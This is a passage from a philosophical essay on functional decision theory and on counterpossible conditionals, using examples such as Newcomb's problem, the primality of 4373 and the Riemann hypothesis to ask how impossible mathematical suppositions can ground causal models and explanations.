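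Uncertainty about its own action does not reliably help the agent either. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces this problem can still make the same mistake when it reasons about the case in which it does. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent chooses between $1 and $100, but very rarely a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it otherwise would, and it then needs a $1,000 check-up. An evidential agent that almost always takes the $1 will conclude that taking the $100 would mean a cosmic ray had struck, leaving it with a net loss of $900. It therefore takes the $1 and never sees evidence that this was a mistake.

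A better repair is to force the agent to try each option occasionally, at moments it cannot predict. Over many similar problems, it learns what each option leads to. But an action done unpredictably can have different results from the same action done habitually. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's code. The interviewer may overlook a rare random theft but would not hire someone who steals habitually. An agent that learned about stealing only from its random thefts would overestimate the value of stealing.

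### Whether the advice is good

Even if someone solved all these problems and could give the agent the right graph, many philosophers would reject the advice. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes. A functional agent that sees $1,000,000 in box B does not hold the box's contents fixed while it compares its options. It uses the observation only to determine which variable to intervene on, namely what its procedure returns when both boxes are full. Box B is 99 per cent likely to be full if that output is one-boxing and 1 per cent likely if it is two-boxing, so the agent leaves behind $1,000 that it can see.

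MacAskill (*A critique of functional decision theory*, 2019) objects that this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, the requirement that an agent who is certain of each option's outcome should choose the best one. MacAskill also considers the theory deeply indeterminate, because there is no sharp fact about when two systems run the same algorithm. The calculator with the shortcut is a mild example of this indeterminacy.

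Schwarz describes someone who can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. An agent who follows functional decision theory refuses, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since the agent is already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be, but concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. In another example, someone knows that having a child would make them miserable, and believes that their father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, this person would probably not exist. So a functional agent who values existing has the child and is miserable, while a causal agent avoids that misery by not having the child.

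Yudkowsky and Soares answer mainly that functional agents usually find box B full and causal agents usually find it empty. They add that many people who would take both transparent boxes have the opposite intuition about a case with the same structure. In the philosopher Derek Parfit's case, a driver who is very good at detecting lies will rescue a hitchhiker from the desert only if the hitchhiker will pay $1,000 once they reach the city. Most people think the hitchhiker should pay, although by then the rescue is over.

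In another case, Death can predict perfectly whether an agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting there. Survival is worth $1,000,000, and travelling from Damascus to Aleppo costs $1,000. Whichever city a causal agent expects to choose, it prefers the other. On one proposal, it settles on a 50.05 per cent probability of staying in Damascus, which makes it indifferent between the two. It then values each city at $499,500 (Yudkowsky and Soares print $500,500), as if it had about an even chance of survival, although it knows that it has none. Now someone offers it, for $1, a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. Choosing a city with this coin is also worth $499,500 before its price, so the causal agent declines and dies. A functional agent buys the coin and has an even chance of surviving. Schwarz says that most causal decision theorists would not accept that their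 theory gets such cases wrong.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) brought the theory into a leading philosophy journal. It presents new counterexamples to both rival theories. In one, the best action is causally dominated, meaning that another action looks at least as good whatever the state of things outside the agent's control. Levinstein and Soares stipulate that different implementations of the same mathematical function give the same result even in counterfactual cases. This covers exact copies but leaves open how to treat a predictor whose method only resembles the agent's.

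The debate has moved little since then. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, argues among other things that agents who follow the theory would do badly under a law that punished belief in it. A reader on the forum LessWrong replied that one can invent such a law against any theory. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes an impasse between entrenched intuitions and proposes treating the theory as one about commitments. This would remove much of the need for a mathematical variable, because committing before the prediction is an ordinary action with ordinary effects.

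### Holding a value fixed while a program runs

One can also intervene on a computation without supposing anything impossible. *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (Ibeling and Icard, 2018) evaluates "if A were so, B would be so" by running a program under an intervention, which sets some of the program's memory cells to chosen values and ignores every later attempt to overwrite them. The conditional is true if B holds whenever the program stops. An engineer could intervene on a real calculator in this way by locking the memory cell for the result at the wrong number, 669,168.

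We can apply this to Newcomb's problem by writing the whole situation as a program. Suppose that the agent's procedure in fact returns two-boxing and that the predictor is perfect. The result depends on how often the program runs the procedure:

| How the program works | Choice held at one-boxing | Choice held at two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| It runs the procedure once, and uses the stored choice both to fill box B and to pay the agent | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
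| It runs the procedure once to fill box B and again to get the choice | $0 | $1,000 |

An agent who relied on the program in the first row would one-box, and an agent who relied on the program in the second row would two-box. Yet the two programs give the same payoff for every decision procedure as long as nobody interferes with them. The functional graph and the causal graph therefore correspond to two ways of writing the same function, and a modeller who prefers the first program has to justify that choice by something other than its results.

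These interventions also follow weaker laws than interventions on equations. In one of Ibeling and Icard's examples, Alf's neighbours Bea and Cam would each help if Alf were in trouble, unless they saw that the other was already on the way. Each looks once, sees nobody, gets ready and goes. So if Alf were in trouble, both would help. But if Alf were in trouble and Bea were going to help, Cam would see her and stay at home. This can happen in a running program because the fixed value is there from the start and may interrupt the steps that would have followed. In an ordinary causal model, fixing a variable at the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. Also, no general method can determine whether a program with such an intervention will stop with a given result, whereas one can always solve a finite set of non-circular equations like those for 4373.

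*Concrete Causation* (Poellinger 2012) treats causal structure as a way of organising what someone knows. Its graphs combine causal arrows with "epistemic contours", non-causal links along which knowledge passes. Such a link could join the two calculator screens directly, with no extra variable for the product, or join the choice and the prediction in Newcomb's problem. If an intervention on the choice also passes along the link, it changes the prediction, and the agent one-boxes without supposing that a mathematical function has a different value. But knowledge also passes between smoking and the lesion, and an intervention on smoking should not change the lesion. The modeller still has to decide which links an intervention may cross, just as Yudkowsky and Soares have to decide where to draw the arrows from F.

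## Whether conditionals about impossible mathematics can be false

Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible first half a counterpossible. An example is "If 13 were not prime, the cicadas would have evolved a different cycle." The standard account of such conditionals implies vacuism, the view that every counterpossible is true. If vacuism is right, the example would be true with any ending, so we could learn nothing about cicadas from it.

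### Why the standard account makes them all true

On the standard account, developed by Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973), a conditional is true if its second half is true in all the most similar possible worlds where its first half is true. 13 is prime in every possible world, so no world can be a counterexample to a conditional that begins "if 13 were not prime".

A better measure of similarity would not change this, as the philosopher Timothy Williamson shows in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*. His argument assumes only that a conditional's truth depends on which possible worlds make its first half true, and on which of those also make its second half true. If the first half is impossible, there are no worlds of either kind, whatever the second half is, so counterpossibles are either all true or all false. "If 13 were not prime, 13 would not be prime" is surely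 true, so they are all true.

If vacuism were correct, and every conditional with an impossible antecedent were true, several accounts that rely on such conditionals would fail. Baron and colleagues need CF3 and CF4, their conditionals about irrelevant factors of 12 and 13, to be false. Kasirzadeh notes that vacuism would give their theory too many explanations, since the primality of 13 would explain every fact. Functional decision theory would also stop working, because every output that the agent's procedure does not return would lead to every payoff at once.

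### From 5 + 7 = 13 to 0 = 1

Daniel Nolan gave the best-known examples against vacuism in 1997. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) defends them. In one, Thomas Hobbes secretly squares the circle, which is impossible. It seems false that sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared, and true that they would not have. In another, someone asked to add 5 and 7 answers 11. It seems that this answer would still have been wrong if 5 + 7 were 13.

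Williamson argues that it would also have been right:

1. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12.
2. Six more subtractions of 1 from each side give 5 + 0 = 6.
3. Another five give 0 + 0 = 1, so 0 would be 1.
4. The number of right answers was 0, so it would have been 1.

Baron and colleagues discuss a version that goes further. Any number multiplied by 0 is 0, so m × 0 = n × 0 for any m and n. If 0 were 1, then m × 1 = n × 1, so m = n and all numbers would be equal. They reply that this argument keeps too much ordinary arithmetic in place.

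Williamson's best evidence comes from proofs by contradiction. Suppose 5 were the largest prime, and take 5! + 1 = 121. None of 2, 3 and 5 divides 121, so 121 would be prime. But 121 is larger than 5, so it would also be composite. The same reasoning works for any supposed largest prime, and mathematicians naturally state it with "if … were". To make "If 5 were the largest prime, 121 would be both prime and composite" false, an opponent of vacuism has to consider an impossible world where some of this reasoning fails, and so seems to be rejecting a valid proof.

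Under vacuism, counterpossibles can still be informative, and they must still be established before anyone can use them. "If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true on this view, but Andrew Wiles could not have shortened his proof by citing this conditional, because nobody had yet established it. Williamson compares counterpossibles to "every unicorn is a fish", which logicians count as true because there are no unicorns.

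### Why some of them seem false

According to Williamson, people judge a conditional by supposing its first half and asking whether its second half would then hold. This leads them to follow a rule of thumb that if they accept "if A, then B", they should reject "if A, then not B". He cites psychological experiments in which people treat such pairs as inconsistent. The rule works when A is possible, but when A is impossible it leads people to reject a true conditional.

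Williamson's arithmetical example is "if 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would also be divisible by 3". This seems false because the number after a multiple of 3 is never a multiple of 3. But a slightly longer argument supports it. Since 288 is 3 × 96, if 3 also divided 289, it would divide the difference, which is 1, and so it would also divide 289 + 1. On his account, people conclude that the conditional is false before they find the longer argument, and they stop looking.

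Berto and colleagues answer with two pairs of conditionals. It seems true that if it were raining and not raining, it would be raining, and also true that it would not be raining. Under the same supposition, it seems false that it would be Tuesday, and also false that it would not be Tuesday. The rule of thumb predicts neither pattern, since it requires people to accept one member of a pair before rejecting the other. Williamson uses a pair like the first to show that the rule is fallible, but this doesn't explain why people fail to apply it there.

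In *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, Torza (2026) finds a conflict between the heuristic and Williamson's view that something is necessary if it would hold whatever else were the case. The number 4373 is prime, and we accept that if it were not prime, it would not be prime. Under the heuristic, we therefore reject "if 4373 were not prime, it would be prime". We should then conclude that 4373 is only contingently prime, and that every other necessary truth is contingent too. People plainly do not think this way. Torza suggests that they refuse to accept contradictory results only when the supposition is consistent.

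This change is compatible with vacuism, but it seems to weaken Williamson's explanation. Someone who knows that 289 cannot be divisible by 3 would no longer have a rule for rejecting the conditional about 290, yet that conditional still sounds false.

### How much arithmetic to keep

Berto and colleagues keep most of the standard account but add impossible worlds, where any set of sentences may be true. They assume that impossible worlds are irrelevant when the first half of a conditional is possible, so the usual logic still applies to those conditionals. For counterpossibles, they give up the principle that whatever follows logically from the second half would also hold. In classical logic one contradiction implies any other, so this principle would make it true that if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be both raining and not raining.

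They answer the argument about 5 + 7 by comparing what we must hold fixed to reach each conclusion. To conclude that the answer was wrong, we need only the question, the answer 11, and the fact that 11 is not 13. Williamson's argument that it was right also needs the rules for subtracting 1 from each side and the link between having one right answer and being right. In a mathematical proof we would hold all of this fixed, so the conditionals about the largest prime are true. But someone could also say that if there were a greatest number, there would be a greatest prime. That speaker is not holding fixed that every number has a successor.

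Williamson objects that one can escape any valid argument by claiming that the context has changed. Also, if context determined whether we keep ordinary arithmetic, a conclusion as absurd as "121 would be both prime and composite" should make us give up some of that arithmetic, yet the proof remains convincing. This shows that arithmetic stays fixed in proofs, which Berto and colleagues accept, but not that it stays fixed when someone asks about a wrong answer or a cicada.

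Philosophers who think these conditionals can be false still have no general way to decide which impossible worlds are relevant. Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno proposed ranking them partly by how many of their sentences conflict with the background facts. Williamson doubts that counting can work when each world contains infinitely many sentences.

*Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists* takes the middle position that counterpossibles are non-vacuous only when read as claims about knowledge or evidence. This reading would suit Halpern's agent, who has not checked whether 4373 is prime. It would not help Baron and colleagues, because cicadas evolved their cycles without anyone knowing arithmetic.

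### Conditionals that mathematicians reject

Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, offers examples that do not depend on philosophers' intuitions. They concern problems that no algorithm can decide, meaning that no step-by-step procedure always gives the right yes-or-no answer in a finite time. Three such problems are determining whether a sentence of standard logic is valid (the validity problem), whether a program will eventually stop (the halting problem), and whether a sentence of arithmetic is true. Jenny argues that algorithms are abstract objects, so if no algorithm for a problem exists, none could have existed.

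Mathematicians nevertheless ask which of these problems would be decidable if another were. In a 1958 textbook, Martin Davis introduces the subject by asking, "If we could solve P, what else could we solve?" If the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be decidable too, but it is false that arithmetical truth would also be decidable.

The proofs use an oracle machine, a computer that can get the correct answer to any question about one chosen problem. With an oracle for validity, a program can solve the halting problem, but no program can work out all the truths of arithmetic. Mathematicians say that the halting problem is reducible to the validity problem and that arithmetical truth is not. If reducibility means what the counterfactuals express, vacuism makes every undecidable problem reducible to every other, which leaves almost nothing to study in the theory of reducibility.

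A vacuist can reply that the definition with oracles contains no counterfactual. Jenny agrees that this definition picks out the right relation but denies that our understanding of reducibility begins with it. In his 1967 textbook, Hartley Rogers rejects a narrower definition because it excludes a case in which one problem is intuitively reducible to another. Readers must therefore already understand reducibility, which Rogers had explained with a counterfactual. Jenny also argues that these counterfactuals are not disguised claims about logical consequence. Adding a premise never invalidates a logical consequence, but it can make one of these counterfactuals false. It is true that if the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would still be undecidable, but the conditional becomes false if we also suppose that arithmetical truth is decidable.

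The argument from textbooks may show more about how people learn the theory than about what its theorems require. Still, Williamson's rule of thumb explains these judgements poorly. The mathematicians know that the supposition leads to a contradiction, so they have not overlooked a longer derivation. They reject the conditional about arithmetical truth because they have proved that no program can do the conversion.

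Jenny also avoids the problem of ranking impossible worlds, at least for this subject. Each "world" represents a collection of problems that are decidable together. The actual world is at the bottom, and more problems become decidable as one moves up. This ordering comes from the mathematics of reducibility, which provides no similar ordering for worlds where 13 is composite.

### An experiment with biologists

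McLoone, Grützner and Stuart (2022) tested how scientists judge counterpossibles, in a study with the same main title as Jenny's. They used the logistic equation for the growth of a population of size N:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K).

Here r is the growth rate and K is the carrying capacity, the largest population that the habitat can support. The equation treats N as continuous, so a population that satisfied it exactly would sometimes include a fraction of a living rabbit. After explaining this and the difference between breaking a law of nature and being impossible in the strongest sense, the researchers asked 86 biologists about two conditionals. Not everyone answered both:

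| If a population of rabbits satisfied the equation's assumptions, it would eventually | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| equal the carrying capacity | 51 | 25 |
| go extinct | 14 | 54 |

Many participants explained their answers by citing what the equation implies, and none called a conditional true because its first half was impossible. Of the 69 who gave an opinion on fractional rabbits, 35 thought them possible in the strongest sense, so for them the conditionals were not counterpossibles. The study found no significant link between these opinions and answers about extinction (p = 0.33).

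The first conditional is a worse test than McLoone and colleagues realised. They count "true" as correct and say that some participants misunderstood the mathematics, for example by thinking that the population approaches K without ever reaching it. Those participants were right, because the solution is N = K / (1 + ce⁻ʳᵗ), where c depends on the starting population. Unless the population starts at K, it approaches K but never equals it. Of the 38 participants with doctorates who judged this conditional, 18 called it false. The researchers' error does not hurt the main finding, because these participants were also reasoning from the equation.

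The study does less to settle the dispute about arithmetic. The impossibility concerned rabbits, and the equation itself is consistent, so McLoone and colleagues propose impossible worlds that obey all of mathematics. They say that their proposal gives no guidance on mathematically false suppositions. All the participants also answered the questions in the same order. Williamson already accepts that people find some counterpossibles false. He could say that the equation shows only that the rabbits would survive, and that the biologists used the rule of thumb to conclude that "they would go extinct" is false.

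### Solving equations instead of comparing worlds

Evaluating a conditional in a causal model doesn't require a ranking of worlds, because equations that are not circular still have exactly one solution after an intervention. If we set P to 0 in M₁, Halpern's first model of 4373, then S is 0, so "S would be 0" is true and "S would be 1" is false. In M₂, the same intervention makes S equal 1, so the truth values are reversed. Neither model makes both conditionals true, so the rule that Williamson considers fallible has no exceptions here.

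Two models of the sum 5 + 7 show what this leaves undecided. In both, T is the value of 5 + 7, A is the answer given, which is 11, and Q is 1 if the answer is right. In the first model, Q is 1 exactly when A = T. The second adds a variable Z for the value of 0 + 0, with the equation Z = T − 12, which sums up Williamson's twelve subtractions. It also makes Q equal to 1 whenever Z is 1, because 0 would then equal 1, so giving no right answers would be the same as giving one.

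| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | T = 12, Q = 0 | T = 12, Z = 0, Q = 0 |
| T ← 13 | T = 13, Q = 0 | T = 13, Z = 1, Q = 1 |

The first model gives Nolan's result, and the second gives the result Williamson argues for, that the answer would have been right. Both match ordinary arithmetic when nobody intervenes, and neither leads to a contradiction. Even in the second, the numbers do not all become equal, because the model has no equation for that step. The modeller's choice of equations determines how much arithmetic the model keeps. A vacuist could therefore accept both calculations and say that they only describe what the modeller wrote down.

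Experiments can show which equation is right for a forest fire but not for a mathematical fact. For mathematical facts, a general theorem can sometimes show this instead. Jenny's true conditional is supported by a program that converts answers about validity into answers about halting. Fermat's theorem similarly supports claims about what would follow if 4373 were still prime but had a different remainder. It does not support claims about what would follow if 4373 were composite, so it does not favour M₁ over M₂.

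A theorem may also fail to fit into an equation. The validity and halting problems are each reducible to the other, so if either were decidable, both would be. Let V be 1 if validity is decidable and 0 if not, and define H the same way for halting. The equation H = V gives the right result when we set V to 1, but not when we set H to 1, because V stays at 0. Adding V = H makes the equations circular and gives them two solutions, with both variables at 0 or both at 1. A modeller could instead use a constraint, as Beckers and colleagues did for total cholesterol, but would then have to choose which variable to disconnect before each intervention.

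## Whether the variable stands for a fact, a sentence or a belief

One can set P to 0, solve the remaining equations and read off S without deciding what P stands for. P might record a fact about the number 4373, the truth of the sentence "4373 is an odd prime", or what some agent believes about 4373. The choice matters once someone sets P to 0, because it determines what the intervention changes:

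| P stands for | Setting P to 0 changes | Could this happen? |
|---|---|---|
| a fact | the number 4373 | no |
| a sentence | what "4373" or "prime" means | yes |
| a belief | what an agent thinks about 4373 | yes |

Reading P as a sentence or a belief is attractive because changing P is then ordinary rather than impossible. But either reading may replace the question people ask when they say "if 4373 were not prime" with a different one.

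### The number itself is otherwise

Baron and colleagues mean their conditionals to be about numbers. They accept that 17 is necessarily prime and that nobody could run an experiment in which it is composite. But people can suppose something without being able to bring it about. Nobody can change the past, yet people still ask what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown her rock.

An opponent can reply that the past could have gone differently, but we cannot even entertain 17 being composite. Baron and colleagues take this worry seriously. Their answer, which they admit is blunt, is that people can entertain impossible things, such as water being H₃O. People also entertain both the truth and the falsity of Goldbach's conjecture, one of which is impossible.

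It is also unclear what would make the supposition about 4373 rather than some other number. *A conventionalist account of distinctively mathematical explanation* (Povich 2023) describes Kuorikoski's version of this problem. Kuorikoski holds that a counterfactual can explain something only if it concerns the same object under different conditions. Someone who tries to imagine 4373 with an extra factor may be thinking of a different mathematical object. The conditional would then only classify numbers, like the observation that 4371 is composite and 4373 is prime.

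Baron and colleagues compare the number 17 to Malcolm Turnbull, who was prime minister of Australia when they wrote. We can ask what would have happened if he had not been prime minister. Some philosophers think the question is about Turnbull because the person in the imagined situation resembles him closely enough. For Saul Kripke, we just stipulate that it is about Turnbull. Baron and colleagues think we can stipulate in the same way that we are talking about 17. They concede that this fails if 17 is essentially prime, so that nothing composite could be that number, but they doubt that all the properties of numbers are essential.

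We can stipulate which number we are talking about, but that doesn't determine what else would be true of it if it were composite. We know enough about Australian politics to work out who might have led the country instead of Turnbull, but if 4373 were composite, we would have no reason to prefer M₁, in which it is not a sum of two squares, to M₂, in which it is.

### The words mean something else

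Robert Stalnaker, whose account of conditionals leads to vacuism, also had an account of mathematical ignorance. In *Inquiry* (1984), he identifies what someone believes with the set of possible worlds where the belief is true. Every mathematical truth holds in all possible worlds, so on this view there is only one mathematical truth to believe, and everyone believes it. But people may not know which sentences express it. Someone who wonders whether 4373 is prime is wondering whether the sentence "4373 is prime" expresses that truth.

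The advantage of this view is that it needs only possible worlds. Suppose people wrote numbers in base nine. The numeral "4373" would then name 4 × 729 + 3 × 81 + 7 × 9 + 3, which is 3225. Changing the base changes which sentences are true:

| Base | "4373" names | "4373 is prime" | "4373 leaves remainder 1 on division by 4" | "4373 is a sum of two squares" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ten | 4373 | true | true | true (62² + 23²) |
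| nine | 3225 = 3 × 5² × 43 | false | true | false |
| thirteen | 9389 = 41 × 229 | false | true | true (70² + 67²) |

The row for base nine has the same values as the composite setting of M₁, and the row for base thirteen has the same values as the composite setting of M₂. A modeller could therefore reproduce the agent's uncertainty about P and S without any impossible worlds.

However, someone who has not done the trial divisions still knows which base the number is written in. The philosopher Hartry Field made this kind of point into a general objection. Suppose an agent knows that we write numbers in base ten and knows what "prime" means. "4373 is prime" is true in every possible world where those rules of language hold, so the agent knows that the sentence is true, and we are back to logical omniscience. Stalnaker answered that people keep their beliefs in separate compartments and may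 not have put the rules together. This is plausible, but it explains the ignorance by unfinished reasoning and no longer needs the unusual meanings.

Baron and colleagues raise a different objection using the Riemann hypothesis, the claim that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some easily described ones, all lie on a single line. When they wrote in 2017, nobody knew whether it was true. One could ask what would be the case if it were true, or if it were false, and both questions were plainly about the hypothesis. But one of the two cases was impossible. Someone who thinks suppositions about impossible mathematics are really about words has to say that, in the impossible case, "the Riemann hypothesis" referred to a different claim.

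Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with the AI model Claude, as Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). On this view, the question about its falsity was therefore the one that had always been about a change of vocabulary, but it is hard to believe that the proof revealed this.

Stalnaker's own view partly avoids the objection because it treats each of the two questions as being about whether a certain sentence expresses a truth. But the view still needs the separate compartments to explain how mathematicians who understood every word of the hypothesis could be unsure of it.

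### Mathematics as rules for using words

Povich accepts that these conditionals are about rules of language and denies that this leaves anything out. On his conventionalist view, mathematical truths express rules for using words. For example, "3 is prime" expresses the rule that we may apply "prime" wherever we may apply "3". Supposing that the mathematics is different therefore means supposing that we follow different rules.

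Povich's main example is Terry, who fails to untie a trefoil knot, the simplest knotted closed loop, which can't be untied without cutting. Topologists call a plain ring the unknot. We can read the conditional "if the trefoil knot were equivalent to the unknot, Terry's knot would have been equivalent to the unknot" in two ways. In the first, we keep our own rules and imagine other people who use "trefoil knot" differently, which would make no difference to Terry's knot. In the second, we imagine adopting their rules ourselves, in which case we would call his knot equivalent to the unknot. Povich holds that the conditional is true on the second reading, which the philosopher Iris Einheuser calls "counterconceptual".

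People do sometimes explain a fact by citing a decision about what a word means. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union (IAU) redefined "planet" in a way that excludes Pluto. Povich observes, following Kocurek, Jerzak and Rudolph, that "Pluto is not a planet because of the IAU's decision" seems literally true, although the decision had no effect on Pluto itself.

This gives Povich an answer to Kuorikoski, since the object that stays the same is the word, identified by its spelling. It also gives him a possible intervention, because one could in principle change people's brains or habits so that they followed the new rule. He agrees that "Terry failed because of how people talk" is false on the ordinary reading. But he thinks that someone who wants a deeper explanation is confused, like someone who wants more than the meaning of "bachelor" to explain why Terry cannot make his sister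 a bachelor.

This answer works only for those who accept conventionalism, which Povich knows many philosophers don't. It also doesn't settle how much arithmetic to keep. On his test, a conditional about impossible mathematics is true exactly when its second half follows from the background facts by the new rule and the unchanged old ones. In the cicada case, the new rule forbids applying "prime" to 13. But if the rules for division are unchanged, one can still derive that 13 is prime. From this contradiction one could also derive that the cicadas keep their 13-year cycles, so one has to give up some of the old rules too. Povich grants that one has to decide which rules to keep, and that these decisions parallel the ones Baron and colleagues face.

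### The agent believes something else

A modeller could instead say that a mathematical variable describes a person who has not finished thinking. P = 0 then represents a possibility that the person has not ruled out. This reading does not require 4373 to be composite or the language to change. It also fits the example of the two calculators, where the variable for the product represented an observer's uncertainty.

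This reading is incomplete when the fact to be explained is physical. Changing what people believe about 13 would not affect the cicadas, so one still has to say why number theory helps explain their cycles. Knowles and Saatsi (2019), in *Mathematics and Explanatory Generality*, offer an account that fits, although they don't discuss what such variables stand for. They ask why the greater generality of explanations that use mathematics seems to make them better, and answer that the mathematics only makes a physical dependence easier for people to grasp and reason with.

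In one of Knowles and Saatsi's examples, which has the same arithmetic as the strawberries, a philosopher tries to divide 23 ideas evenly among three sections of a paper. A long list could describe how her failure depends on the number of ideas: with one idea she fails, with two she fails, with three she succeeds, and so on. The list needs no mathematics, because logicians can express "there are exactly two ideas" without referring to numbers. Knowles and Saatsi imagine it continuing to 3 × 10⁸⁴ ideas, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. It would then contain every answer anyone could reasonably want, so the fact about division by 3 gives a better explanation only because nobody could use the list.

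In the version for cicadas, 13 and 17 years are the periods from 12 to 18 years that coincide least often with periods shorter than 12 years. Defenders of mathematical objects prefer the theorem about primes because it also applies elsewhere. On a fixed-gear bicycle with 14 teeth on the rear cog, for example, a front cog with 47 teeth wears the rear tyre less than one with 48 or 49, because 47 and 14 share no factor above 1. With 47 teeth, the pedals have to turn 14 times before the wheel is back where it started, compared with 7 times for 48 teeth and twice for 49. Knowles and Saatsi reply that a biologist would not understand cicadas any better after thinking about bicycles.

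That seems right about cicadas, but their argument covers only explanations of physical facts, and only the advantage that comes from generality. When someone asks why 4373 is a sum of two squares, there is no physical dependence that the mathematics could make easier to grasp. If P stands for a belief here, the explanation has to rely on the agent's epistemic state alone.

### Whether an explanation can hold for one person and fail for another

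Kasirzadeh objects to making possibility relative to an agent. She criticizes an approach she takes from the philosopher Franz Huber, because Halpern had not yet published his account. She argues that what someone considers possible can show whether that person accepts a conditional about impossible mathematics, but not whether the conditional is true. An explanation requires a true conditional, and its truth should not vary from person to person.

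Halpern's models do produce this kind of variation. Compare two conditionals, both of which end "4373 would not be a sum of two squares":

| Supposition | Accepts M₁ | Accepts M₂ | Unsure which |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4373 is composite and leaves remainder 1 | true | false | undecided |
| 4373 is prime but does not leave remainder 1 | true | true | true |

Halpern cites Kasirzadeh's paper but does not answer this objection. Explanations depend on the agent in his account, and he considers this a merit because anyone who explains a theorem has to tailor the explanation to what the listeners know or understand.

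The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Whether a fact would be news to a listener depends on the listener, but it is not a matter of opinion. Likewise, whether "P = 1 and R = 1" explains S = 1 depends on the epistemic state, but once we specify that state, the answer is the same for everyone.

Kasirzadeh's objection has force against the conditional about a composite 4373. Since nothing seems to make either M₁ or M₂ the correct model, the person's epistemic state determines whether the primality of 4373 counts as a cause, and not only whether it is new to them. The other conditional follows from Fermat's theorem, so anyone who rejects it is mistaken. The objection therefore undermines the explanation "P = 1", which Halpern's definition allows for someone who accepts M₁, but not his longer explanation "P = 1 and R = 1", which relies only on the conditional from Fermat's theorem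 to show causation.

### Not knowing and intervening

Halpern's analysis provides another reason why the variables cannot stand only for what an agent is unsure about. R is 1 in every setting that his agent considers possible, yet R = 1 is the cause of S = 1 in the analysis. Showing this requires setting R to 0, so the model has to allow that value even though the agent knows that R is not 0.

Halpern's formal definitions separate these two things. Each model lists the values that each variable can take, and an intervention can set a variable to any value on its list. Learning something removes settings from the agent's epistemic state but doesn't change the lists. The account needs both kinds of impossible value. The agent can learn something from P's value only if the agent was unsure about P, and a fact the agent already knows can be a cause only if an intervention can set R to a value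 the agent knows to be wrong.

The Riemann hypothesis shows what happens when the uncertainty ends. Let H be 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 otherwise. Let E be 1 if the number of primes up to x always differs from a standard estimate by at most some fixed multiple of √x × log x, and 0 otherwise. Helge von Koch proved in 1901 that E is 1 if H is 1, and the converse also holds, so a modeller can write E = H. Until November 2026, a number theorist would have considered both settings where H is 1 and settings where H is 0 possible.

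Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared full confidence in the proof. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent checking programs had accepted it. A number theorist who trusts these checks can now discard every setting where H is 0.

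In the settings that remain, setting H to 0 still makes E equal to 0. If the hypothesis were false, the number of primes would sometimes differ more from the estimate. The proof does not affect this conditional, because the argument for it relied on the theorem connecting H and E, not on doubt about H. The conditional probability of E = 0 given H = 0 is now 0/0, and nobody needs to prepare for discovering that the hypothesis is false. But one can still ask what would follow if it were false, as one could in 2017.

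The number theorist may also want to know why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge did not accompany the proof with an ordinary paper, and the Lean community look forward to work that explains the proof's new ideas. Someone who trusts the checking programs but has not followed the argument knows that H is 1 but not what H depends on. In a larger model with an equation for H, this person would consider only settings where H is 1, but the equation for H could differ between those settings.

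## What fixes the direction of dependence between mathematical facts

The equation E = H makes an estimate of the number of primes (E) depend on the Riemann hypothesis (H). Since each implies the other, a modeller could just as well write H = E. The two equations allow the same pairs of values but give different results under interventions. Setting E to 0 leaves H at 1 under E = H but changes H to 0 under H = E.

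Timing or intervention usually shows which physical fact depends on which. Lightning strikes before the forest burns, and pushing a barometer's needle doesn't change the air pressure. Mathematical facts have no dates, and nobody can change them. Many theorems also hold in both directions. For example, x − 2 is a factor of a polynomial exactly when 2 is a root. Yet the idea that necessary facts depend on one another in a definite order is very old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle held that to know a fact scientifically is to know "the cause on which the fact depends", and also that the fact could not be otherwise.

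### Three explanations of why 37 divides 123321

In *Challenges Facing Counterfactual Accounts of Explanation in Mathematics*, Lange (2021) grants that some conditionals about impossible mathematics are false, so his objections do not rely on vacuism. He argues that theories based on such conditionals still make explanation too easy, fail to capture its asymmetry, and do not account for why some proofs explain and others do not. He adds that more information about what depends on what can even mean less explanation.

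Halpern discusses one of Lange's examples, the fact that 37 divides 123321. (His text misprints the number as 123284 when he introduces it.) On the kind of theory Lange attacks, there are at least three explanations:

- 123321 is 123284 + 37, 37 divides 123284, and adding 37 never affects divisibility by 37.
- 123321 is 123358 − 37, 37 divides 123358, and subtracting 37 never affects it either.
- 123 + 321 = 444, 37 divides 444, and 37 divides a number exactly when it divides the sum of the number's three-digit groups.

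The last rule appears in a collection of number curiosities on the website PrimePages (2003). It works here because 999 is 27 × 37 and 123321 is 123 × 999 + 444.

All three explanations meet the two conditions that Reutlinger and colleagues place on explanations. The facts cited imply the result, and if 37 did not divide 123284, it would not divide 123321. But the first two explanations are hardly illuminating. Reutlinger and colleagues can answer that their conditions are only necessary. In *Quasi-Interventionism*, Millson, Khalifa and Doble concede that no existing theory of this type, including their own, gives sufficient conditions. Halpern cannot give this answer, because he offers a definition, which must give sufficient conditions too.

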